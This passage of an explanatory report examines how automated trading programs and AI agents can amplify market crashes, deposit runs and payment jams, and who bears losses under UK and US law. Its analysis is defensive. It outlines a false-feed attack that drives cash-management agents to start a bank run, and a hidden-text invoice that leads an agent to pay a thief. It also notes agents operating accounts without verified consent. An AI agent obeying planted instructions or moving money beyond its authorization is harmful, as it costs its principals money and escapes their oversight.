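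The value of *f* depends on how many buyers there are. Many offers to buy on an exchange come from firms that plan to resell within seconds or minutes, and their programs often stop buying when prices move sharply. If half the buyers withdraw, $50 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. Then *f* is 1, and each fall causes another just as large until the sellers run out or the buyers return.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

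The best-documented flash crash happened on May 6, 2010. The standard account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written jointly by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

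Prices had been falling all day because of bad economic news from Europe. A mutual fund company wanted to protect its shares against further falls by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The media identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

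| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells many times a second, are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
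| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number that morning. CME's software pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its price before the crash. |

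On May 6 the company sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier program of at least that size, it had used both manual trading and software that considered price and time, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000.

The volume target created a feedback loop of its own. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Suppose the program sells 9% of total volume and everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells goes straight to a lasting owner, the program settles at about 990 sales a minute. If each contract changes hands five times in total, volume rises to about 18,200 and the program sells about 1,640 a minute. At eight times, it sells about 3,200. At twelve or more, sales would keep accelerating, because each contract sold would add at least twelve to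 volume, and 9% of twelve is more than one. Kyle concludes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this effect sped up the sale and probably increased its effect on the price.

By 2:45, sales that were very small for a market of this size could move the price. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, said the E-mini fell 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second when several traders sold 1,100 contracts. Those contracts were worth roughly $60 million.

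The five-second pause came from a CME rule called Stop Logic, which applies when a chain of stop orders would move the price too far. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed. The pause gave buyers time to place orders, although we can't tell from a single event whether the fall would have ended then anyway.

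Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Many trading firms had set their own software to pause automatically when prices looked wrong. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders then matched placeholder bids that market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly sold for one cent. Exchanges later canceled trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

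### Who or what was to blame

CME Group objected to the regulators' emphasis on a single order. In a reply that Misunderstood Finance (2010) reposted, it called the orders a legitimate hedge and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. But volume is a poor measure of the selling's impact, because much of it was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. CME also told the SEC that its markets had functioned properly.

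The fund company's sale of 75,000 contracts is better compared with the number of contracts buyers were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues examined trades from over 15,000 accounts on May 6 and the three days before. They classified the 16 most active accounts that kept small holdings as high-frequency traders. Those accounts made up 34% of trading on the earlier days and 29% on May 6, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500.

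Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as before it, whereas the pattern for the slower market makers changed. High-frequency traders normally sold soon after buying, so on May 6 others had to absorb the fund's contracts. Most of the excess went to traders who could sell shares or index funds elsewhere at the same time, which spread the fall from futures to the stock market. Kyle concludes in his slides that high-frequency traders held too little to have caused or prevented the crash, although their selling made part of it worse.

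Researchers still disagree about some details, including how the fund's program placed its orders. The data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini. Sarao had used spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. On May 6, 2010, his software kept up to $200 million of sell orders just above the market price, at times more than a fifth of the visible offers to sell. The order book would have shown trading programs far more sellers than there really were. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire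 fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

Sarao's plea established that he had placed fake orders, but not that they caused the crash. He had switched off the spoofing software by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later concluded that the fake orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that a large sale in a market with few buyers could explain it without them. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and that still seems the best reading. Spoofing may have made an unsettled market slightly worse, but the size and speed of the fund's order mattered more.

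### Knight Capital's missing stop

On August 1, 2012, a software fault nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms. Price feedback played little part. According to the SEC's order against Knight, a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders. The new software reused a signal that had once activated an old function, and the missed server still had that function.

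The old function was designed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and send them until the customer had all the shares. But Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades years earlier, so the function did not stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Within 45 minutes Knight held about $6.65 billion in positions it did not want, and it lost over $460 million on them.

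Knight's software had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as warnings. Staff were able to step in a few minutes after trading began, but they did not yet understand the problem and made it worse. They blamed the new software and removed it from the seven correctly updated servers, which then began making the same mistake as the eighth.

Investors rescued Knight with $400 million within a week. The fault moved the prices of some shares by more than 10%, but other firms did not run the same code and the market as a whole kept working.

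### The false report of an explosion

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell about 1% in roughly two minutes, cutting the value of its companies by about $136 billion. The agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

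The attackers needed only one account that many traders trusted, and they did not break into any trading system. The selling could have come from three groups: programs that some firms used to scan the news for words such as "explosion", people who read the message themselves, and other programs that reacted to the falling price without reading any news. Many commentators blamed the news-scanning programs, but the public record does not show how much of the selling came from each group.

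Ross and colleagues gave their simulated traders false commentary that lasted for the entire simulation. Anyone could check whether there had been an explosion at the White House, but a false report that a flour mill was close to bankruptcy might go uncorrected for days.

### What exchanges changed

After 2010 US regulators and exchanges introduced several protections:

| Protection | How it works |
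|---|---|
| Price bands | Shares cannot trade too far from their average price over the last five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. |
| Market-wide halts | If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. The same happens at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. |
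| Order checks | Brokers must have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above a set limit before they reach an exchange. |
| Clearer cancellation rules | Exchanges announce in advance how far a price must be from normal before they cancel a trade. |
| No placeholder quotes | Market makers must offer prices reasonably close to the market. |

The first two are circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt or slow activity once it crosses a set limit. A market-wide circuit breaker already existed in 2010, but it required a 10% fall in a different index, the Dow Jones. On May 6 the Dow fell about 9%, so trading continued, though the present 7% rule would have halted it.

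The rule requiring order checks was already in force when Knight's software went wrong, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. A check can also stop only part of a mistaken order. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's software blocked $255 billion and passed the remaining $189 billion to a trading program. The warning was a list of 711 messages, with only the first 18 visible, and the trader could dismiss it. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order, and a leading Swedish index briefly fell about 8%. A fixed limit on the order's total size would have helped more than another warning the trader could dismiss.

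When US share prices dropped sharply at the opening on August 24, 2015, the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy the fund when it becomes too cheap. With some of those shares paused, traders could not tell what the fund was worth, so many stopped buying, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. The bands prevented trades at one cent but made it harder to price anything that depended on a paused share.

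Something similar may have happened across two markets in October 2016, when the British pound fell about 9% against the dollar during early trading in Asia. CME paused trading in its pound futures. Some currency dealers' software based its quotes on the futures price, and central bankers who studied the crash thought the pause had probably led dealers to withdraw.

Market-wide halts worked better in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. On four days, US shares fell by 7%, which triggered a 15-minute halt, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Prices still fell further after the halts, and the S&P 500 closed 12% lower on March 16. The halts were not meant to prevent such losses, since investors had a real reason to think companies were worth less. A halt is more useful when the trading itself causes the fall.

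A badly chosen trading limit can make a fall in prices worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5%, and for the rest of the day after it fell 7%. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell quickly once the market was close to the first limit. On January 7 the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of use.

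CME pauses trading when prices move abnormally fast. It once stopped yen futures trading for five seconds after a large mistaken order, according to FX Markets' *Fat-finger error halts yen trading on CME*. Topstep's *CME Velocity Logic* describes the current system, which monitors how far and how fast a price moves.

The record therefore supports short trading pauses, with reservations. They seem to work best when they give buyers time to notice a bargain and when related markets pause together. Flash crashes still happen, and nobody knows how many the pauses have prevented.

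### Traders built on language models

The 2010 programs followed fairly simple rules. A trading agent built on a language model can interpret news and change its plan, so it might recognize that a price of one cent makes no sense. But it might also make the same mistake as thousands of other agents using the same model.

Bank of England officials have become more concerned about this risk. In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned of a "brittle and highly correlated" market (Hall (2024), *Monsters in the deep?*, as reported in FIN., *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*). But in October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

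Hall returned to the subject in November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports concerns that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility, and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Only collusion requires agents to coordinate. The other two could happen if agents respond to the same price without any contact with each other, as the trading programs did in 2010.

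Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in *Agents of change* (June 2026) that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee has since looked at the same problem in trading, payments and investment services.

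None of these warnings describes a crash that AI agents have already caused. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, does describe a recent case of hedge funds with similar strategies selling together. Many of them had borrowed to buy government bonds. When they reduced their borrowing, their sales helped push up the interest rate on French government debt, although the effect on other markets was limited. AI agents that adopted the same strategies would add to an existing problem.

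Researchers can study AI traders in simulated markets without waiting for a crash. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated market with an order book, where language models could set the price of their orders and orders could be partly filled. The models consistently followed the strategies in their instructions. This makes them easier to predict but not necessarily safe, since the program that sold 75,000 contracts in the 2010 flash crash also followed its instructions.

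Central banks have started a larger effort to study AI risks through simulation. In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It said it was running simulations and would test for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a simulated financial market for this kind of research, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

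The BIS's *Project Logos* will give the same investment decisions to language models and to simple rule-based programs, then look for conditions that make their choices more or less alike. According to a poster for the project, it will also examine how stress amplifies the effects and whether interventions can change the agents' behavior. The comparison is valuable because rule-based programs have already caused flash crashes. If language models sold together in a simulation, but less often than the older programs, replacing those programs with language models might make markets safer. The project had not published results by early December 2026.

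Its agents decide how to divide money among investments, which is closer to a pension fund's work than to a high-frequency trader's. The results may therefore apply more to selling over days than to a collapse within minutes. Testing Hall's concern about disappearing buyers would require a separate experiment with agents that act as market makers.

### Shopping without a stock ticker

Most shopping and purchasing agents do not watch a public price that changes every second, so the three cases apply to them to different degrees.

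| Case | Does it need a public price that moves constantly? | Nearest equivalent among agents |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 crash | Yes | Agents that buy sooner because others are buying |
| Knight Capital | No | An agent that repeats an order because it has no record of the first |
| The false news report | No, although falling prices made the effect larger | Agents that all drop a supplier after the same false credit report |

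Knight's error is the easiest to imagine. AP2 leaves the prevention of duplicate purchases mostly to the agent's own software. Suppose a bakery's agent orders $8,000 of flour, loses the confirmation and tries again every minute. After 45 minutes it has ordered $360,000 of flour. A daily spending limit of $10,000 in the bakery's payment system would stop the second payment, but the mill might still accept all 45 orders.

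Price changes usually dampen a runaway loop among shoppers. If agents rush to buy a flight and the airline raises the fare, some of them will stop buying. In the 2010 crash, by contrast, falling prices made some programs sell more.

Automated buying can cause a sudden shortage, much as automated selling can cause a crash. Suppose a chain of shops has 10,000 tins of baby formula and sells 500 on a normal day. Two thousand customers have told their agents to buy four extra tins if the chain's stock falls by half. A late delivery brings stock down to 5,000, the agents try to buy 8,000, and the chain sells out within minutes. Every agent has followed a reasonable instruction, and the price has not changed. A limit of two tins per customer would have left 1,000 tins, enough for two normal days.

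Recovery may also be slower without a public market. In the 2010 flash crash, low prices attracted buyers within minutes, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades because they had recorded them all. A shop that runs out of stock, however, has to wait for a delivery. No public feed shows invoices paid to the wrong account, so a fault like Knight Capital's could also run for days before anyone adds up the losses.

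Bank deposits are more like the baby formula than the E-mini, because a depositor who sees others withdrawing has a reason to withdraw too, even though the value of a deposit has not changed.

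## Deposit runs and jams in payment systems

Banks lend out much of the money their customers deposit, often for years, although many customers can ask for it back at any time. This works because most of them leave their money in the bank. If too many want it at once, the bank has to sell assets quickly, perhaps at a loss, and the last customers in line may not get everything back. Anyone who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first, and the resulting run can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

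### Savers who never switch

Suppose a saver keeps $20,000 in an account that pays 0.5% while another insured bank pays 4%. Staying costs the saver $700 a year, but opening a new account takes an evening, so the saver keeps putting it off. Banks depend on this inertia. If a bank has $5 billion of such deposits and has to start paying 4% to keep them, its costs rise by $175 million a year. If it has put that money into long-term loans at 3%, it would lose money on them.

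Online banking has already weakened this inertia. Koont, Santos and Zingales, in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, found that when US interest rates rise, deposits leave faster from banks with digital platforms, and those banks have to raise their own rates more. An agent could weaken it further, because the saver would no longer need to notice the better rate or fill in the forms.

US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that agents might detect interest rate differences or signs of financial strain and move deposits automatically (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). He thinks this could shorten a bank run to minutes (Now Finance, *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提*, 2026).

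Agents that move deposits to earn more interest should stop once banks offer similar rates. Agents that withdraw deposits on bad news about a bank are more dangerous because each withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the remaining agents more reason to withdraw.

Agents also make it worthwhile to move deposits over smaller risks. Suppose a firm has $1 million in uninsured deposits at a bank and expects to lose 10% of it if the bank fails. If moving the money takes $500 worth of a manager's time, it makes sense once the chance of failure exceeds 0.5%. If an agent can do it for $5, the threshold falls to 0.005%. Rumors that a manager would have ignored could then cause withdrawals, even though every agent has weighed the costs correctly.

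### Forty-two billion dollars in a day

The run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 shows how fast people can withdraw deposits without AI agents. The bank's customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors. On March 8 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits. They asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on March 10, but regulators closed the bank that morning.

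The two amounts together were about 85% of SVB's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure. Washington Mutual, the review's comparison, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. SVB lost deposits about 35 times as fast.

SVB was unusually exposed to a run. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, because most of the money was in accounts far above the $250,000 insurance limit. Many customers also knew each other, and some venture capital firms advised the companies they had invested in to withdraw. Agents monitoring the same news could have withdrawn deposits at the same time without that advice.

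The run spread to USDC, the stablecoin that most x402 payments now use. Its issuer, Circle, had $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves at SVB. Over the weekend, while banks were closed, USDC fell below 90 cents. It recovered after the US government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits. An agent that held USDC that weekend would have had less to spend because of a run on a bank it had never used.

*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses payment records to identify 22 US banks that suffered runs in March 2023, of which only two failed. Large depositors seem to have driven the runs. One agent that manages a big company's cash may therefore affect the risk of a run more than thousands of agents that manage household savings.

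### The same withdrawals over a week and over an hour

A hypothetical bank has $10 billion of deposits. It has $0.8 billion of cash at the central bank and $1.2 billion of government bonds, which it can sell for cash by the next day. It could also borrow $1 billion against its loans, but the central bank needs until day 4 to check them. These sources total $3 billion. Customers want to withdraw $2.5 billion.

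| Day | Cash the bank can have raised | Total withdrawn if spread over a week | Total requested if everyone asks in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2 | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 3 | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 4 | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5 | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

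If customers withdraw $500 million a day, the bank pays everyone and has $500 million left. If they withdraw the same total at a steady rate over one hour, it runs out of cash after about 19 minutes. The bank's assets and customers are the same in both cases.

If the bank had already pledged its bonds and loans to the central bank, it might be able to borrow against them within the hour and meet every request. But the Federal Reserve's review found that SVB had pledged little collateral to the Fed, had not tested its ability to borrow there, and could not move more collateral quickly enough.

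### How banks reuse each other's payments

When a customer moves money to another bank, the old bank has to pay the new one. Banks make large payments to each other through systems such as Fedwire in the US and CHAPS in the UK, which move money between the banks' accounts at the central bank. Each payment settles separately and is final immediately.

In a day, a bank can pay out several times the cash it holds, because it uses the money coming in to make the next payments. Suppose three banks each start the day with $20 million. Bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C $100 million, and C owes A $100 million, all in small payments. If each bank keeps passing on the money it receives, their combined $60 million is enough to make $300 million of payments.

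Now suppose C can receive payments but can't send any:

| Bank | Cash at the start | What it owes | What it manages to pay | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | $100 million to B | $20 million | $0 |
| B | $20 million | $100 million to C | $40 million | $0 |
| C | $20 million | $100 million to A | $0 | $60 million |

C ends up with all the cash, and $240 million remains unpaid. A and B have done nothing wrong and are no poorer, since C still owes A the money.

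The central bank can get most of the payments moving by lending A $80 million. A then finishes paying B, which can finish paying C. When C's systems recover, C pays A the $100 million, and A repays the loan.

Payments can also stop without any technical fault. If each bank waits for the others to pay first, nobody pays, and the system is in gridlock. Payment systems reduce this risk with software that finds offsetting payments, and some require banks to send a certain share of their payments by set times of day.

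### A cyberattack on one big bank

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) used records of Fedwire payments to simulate Bank C's problem for the whole US banking system in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*. They assumed that a cyberattack stopped one major bank from sending payments for a day while it continued to receive them, and counted the other banks whose cash fell far below its usual level.

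An attack on any one of the five most active banks impaired 38% of the rest of the network on average, measured by the banks' assets. The damage varied by day, so an attacker who knew the payment calendar could time the attack to do more damage. Problems at several small banks could also impair much of the system, for instance if the banks all relied on the same technology supplier.

The outcome was much worse when the other banks reacted by hoarding cash. The payments that weren't made then reached more than 2.5 times daily US GDP. Most of them could go through later, so this doesn't mean that anyone lost that much money.

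Less cash would get stuck at a bank that had stopped paying if treasury agents noticed within minutes and held back payments only to that bank. But if they delayed payments to everyone, they would cause the hoarding that did most of the damage in the simulation.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused a similar problem by damaging communications in lower Manhattan. Some banks, including the Bank of New York, had trouble sending payments. The next day, the Federal Reserve lent banks about $46 billion against collateral through its discount window, more than 200 times the daily average of the month before. Payments were slow for several days, but the system did not collapse.

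### A chatbot as cash manager

In the BIS working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), Aldasoro and Desai tested whether an AI agent could decide when a bank should send its payments. They gave a ChatGPT reasoning model, with no special training, small hypothetical scenarios. In some, the agent had to decide whether to send the payments in its queue or save the money in case an urgent one arrived. In others, it had to rank payments when it could not afford them all, or weigh the cost of a delay against the cost of using more cash.

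Much like a careful human cash manager, the agent advised keeping a reserve and putting urgent payments first while trying to limit delays. Aldasoro and Desai concluded that banks could automate routine cash management with general-purpose models, but also discussed the safeguards regulators might need.

These tests covered one bank's decisions, and the results could be quite different if every bank used such an agent. If the agents at banks A, B and C each decided to keep $20 million in reserve, none of them would pay first, even though the three banks had enough cash between them to make every payment. Human managers are also tempted to hold back cash, but over the years they have learned roughly when the other banks pay. An experiment with many agents in one simulated payment system would show whether agents learn this too, and how they behave when one bank stops sending payments.

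### Starting a run with a false report

An attacker can cause a run by spreading rumors, without breaking into a bank. In June 2014, emails and text messages spread rumors that First Investment Bank, one of Bulgaria's largest banks, was in trouble. The rumors were easier to believe because Bulgaria's central bank had taken over another large bank a week earlier. Customers withdrew 800 million leva, about $550 million, within hours. The bank survived with government support, and police arrested several people on suspicion of spreading the rumors.

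With agents, the attacker could aim at whatever the agents read. The attack might go like this:

1. The attacker finds a news site, credit-rating service or data feed that many cash-management agents consult.
2. The attacker takes over the feed or feeds it false information, for example that a bank has missed payments to other banks.
3. The agents move their principals' money to other banks.
4. The withdrawals become news themselves, and people who never saw the false report withdraw too.

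In the example of the bank with $10 billion of deposits, agents controlling 8% of the money could use up the bank's cash before it sold any bonds. The attacker could profit by betting against the bank's shares beforehand.

Fraud checks would probably not stop these transfers, since each one is between accounts in the same customer's name. The agents also wouldn't need a hidden command to make them. They would be acting sensibly on bad information, as with the false claims that Louck and colleagues put on product pages.

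Correcting a false report about a bank might not end the run it started. The withdrawals will already have left the bank short of cash, so an agent that rechecked the facts might still withdraw its money. By contrast, when hackers posted false news of an explosion at the White House in 2013, share prices recovered within minutes of the denial.

It's hard to say how well such an attack would work. In a 2025 study by the research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper, about 60% of the British bank customers surveyed said they were at least somewhat likely to move their money after seeing fake posts about their bank. People often don't do what they say they would in surveys, especially if it involves opening a bank account. An agent with permission to move the money removes that obstacle, but nobody seems to have tested how agents respond to false reports about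 a bank.

### The Bank of England's assessment

According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expressed concern in November 2026 that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. The committee noted that this could happen even if each agent does what its owner intended.

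The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important financial functions limited for now. That fits the Bank of England's October survey, in which almost no firms gave their agents broad autonomy. The committee wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority and independence. In the summary of its November report, the Bank also says that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control individual agents and groups of interacting agents.

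The survey is less reassuring about deposits than about trading or payments between banks, because it covered the AI that financial firms use themselves. The agents that could cause a run would mostly belong to the banks' customers, so even a bank that used no agents could lose its deposits.

About 87% of the US financial experts who responded to a survey in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a major risk, according to Now Finance. That figure covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many worry about deposit runs.

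### Insurance, emergency loans and locked accounts

An agent-driven run is less likely than this may suggest. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that Meta's Muse or another agent will sweep up all consumers' deposits any time soon. Agents can overcome inertia only for people who let them move money, and people who have left their savings earning 0.5% for years probably won't be the first to set one up. This could change if phone makers or large banks offered such agents by default.

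Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to join a bank run. It covers $250,000 per depositor at each US bank and £120,000 in the UK, which is more than most households have. Agents could increase this protection by splitting larger sums among banks. A firm with $1 million could keep $250,000 at each of four banks and have no reason to join a run on any of them. But insurance doesn't stop agents from moving deposits for a better rate, and an agent might still join a run if nobody had told it to consider the insurance.

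Central banks can lend to a bank that has good assets but not enough cash. According to Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, the US banks that survived runs in March 2023 did so by borrowing and then raising their deposit rates, not by selling bonds. Agents that look for the best rate might help here, because a bank that raised its rate could attract new deposits within minutes. But they might also treat the higher rate as a sign of desperation. Instant payments also let deposits leave at night and on weekends, when a bank may find it harder to get a loan from the central bank.

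In the UK, the payment system itself limits how fast money can leave a bank. A bank's outgoing Faster Payments can exceed its incoming ones only up to a cap, which it backs with cash at the Bank of England. This protects the other banks against nonpayment. But customers whose payments don't go through might well conclude that their bank is failing.

Banks can also keep outside agents away from their customers' accounts, and Business Quarter reports that some institutions have restricted such access. Doubts about authorization give banks another reason to do so. According to EconoTimes, Barr said that agents had tried to operate retail customers' accounts at major banks when nobody could verify that the customer had authorized the agent or asked for that particular action. Barr wants agents to have explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what they can do.

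A complete ban on agents would be difficult to enforce. British customers have a legal right to use licensed outside companies to start payments from their accounts, so a bank can't refuse all outside software. The bank also may not be able to distinguish the customer from an agent that logs in with the customer's password, so if the agent sends money to the wrong place, the bank may not know who approved the payment.

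## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

If an agent pays a thief and nobody can recover the money, the loss falls on the customer, a bank, a shop or the company that supplied the agent. Who bears that loss affects security as well as fairness, because companies spend money to prevent losses they would otherwise have to cover. For example, a bank has a reason to question a supplier's new account number if it has to refund every victim, but if it refunds nobody, it can save money by not checking.

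### Cash machines in two countries

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared cash-machine fraud in the United States and Britain in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) and *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). In the US, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In a 1980 case, a New York court believed a Citibank customer, Dorothy Judd, over the bank's computer records.

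When customers disputed a withdrawal, British banks often told them that the bank's systems were secure, so the customer must have made the withdrawal or been careless with the PIN. John Munden, a police officer, was convicted of attempted fraud after he complained about £460 of withdrawals. He won his appeal in 1996, after the building society refused to let the defense's expert examine its systems.

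Anderson found that US banks spent less on security than European banks but suffered less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. British banks had grown careless. The US and Britain differ in many ways, so liability may not explain all of the difference in fraud. But banks that blame their customers, as British banks did, also record less fraud, which would make the difference look smaller than it was.

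In October 2015, card networks in the US shifted the cost of counterfeit fraud to whichever side had not adopted chip technology, the shop or the card's issuer. By March 2019, such fraud had fallen 87% at shops with chip readers, according to Visa. The chips reduced the fraud, but the new rule gave shops a reason to buy the readers.

With agents, it is less obvious who should bear the loss, because several parties could have stopped the same theft. If hidden text in an invoice leads a bakery's agent to pay a thief, the agent's developer could have prevented it from editing bank details, the thief's bank could have questioned a large payment into a new account, and the bakery could have set a lower payment limit. If one of them bears the whole loss, the others have less reason to be careful.

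### The altered invoice in Britain

Suppose the bakery is British, has fewer than ten employees and lost £8,000. RUSI describes two ways it might get the money back.

One route is the law on unauthorized payments. A payment counts as authorized only if the payer consented, but the payer can consent in advance rather than approve each payment. The bank would argue that the bakery consented when it told the agent to settle invoices. The bakery would reply that it had agreed to pay its mill, not an account that a stranger had named in white text. If the bakery is right, the bank normally has to refund the payment by the end of the next business day. This route depends only on how far the bakery's consent extended, not on whether anyone deceived it.

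The law puts the burden of proof on the bank, and a record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough. But customers have a duty to keep their credentials safe, so a bakery that gave its banking password to an agent might lose its refund if the bank could show gross negligence.

The bakery's other route is the reimbursement scheme for authorized push payment fraud, which began in October 2024. It covers consumers, charities and very small businesses for up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. To use it, the bakery would accept that it had authorized the payment. But the scheme applies when fraudsters "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and in this case the fraudster deceived software.

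English courts used to doubt that anyone could deceive a machine, so the Fraud Act 2006 extended fraud to cover false statements submitted to a system that responds without human involvement. The thief could therefore be guilty of fraud, but the act doesn't settle what a bank owes under the reimbursement scheme. It would make sense to read the scheme as covering false statements to machines too, since otherwise the bakery would lose its protection merely because a program read the invoice instead of a clerk.

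A larger firm would not qualify for the scheme, and its contract with the bank may remove some of its rights over unauthorized payments, so it might have to sue.

### The same payment in the United States

An American bakery would have less protection. Regulation E, which sets the refund rules for electronic transfers, covers only accounts held mainly for "personal, family, or household purposes", according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. State commercial law governs a firm's transfers. If the bank and the firm agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the firm usually bears the loss.

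In a fraud that involved no AI agent, thieves posing as a steel supplier emailed new bank details to Studco, a building-products company, which then sent them about $560,000. The name on the payments did not match the name on the account, and the receiving credit union's software produced alerts that nobody read. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for the credit union because it had not actually known about the mismatch. Under that rule, a bank takes on more risk by reading its alerts than by ignoring them. Britain's rule has the opposite effect because the receiving bank pays half of the refund.

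Households do have Regulation E. Suppose a family's agent pays a $2,000 plumbing bill from their bank account, and a thief has altered the bill. A transfer is unauthorized if a "person other than the consumer" started it without authority and the consumer got no benefit. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the software itself is neither. That leaves at least three readings:

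| Who started the transfer? | Result under Regulation E | The family's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The family, using software as a tool | The transfer was not unauthorized | $2,000 |
| The AI company, to which the family gave access | The family is "fully liable" if the company exceeded its authority | $2,000 |
| The thief, acting through the agent | The transfer was unauthorized | At most $50, if the family reports it within two days |

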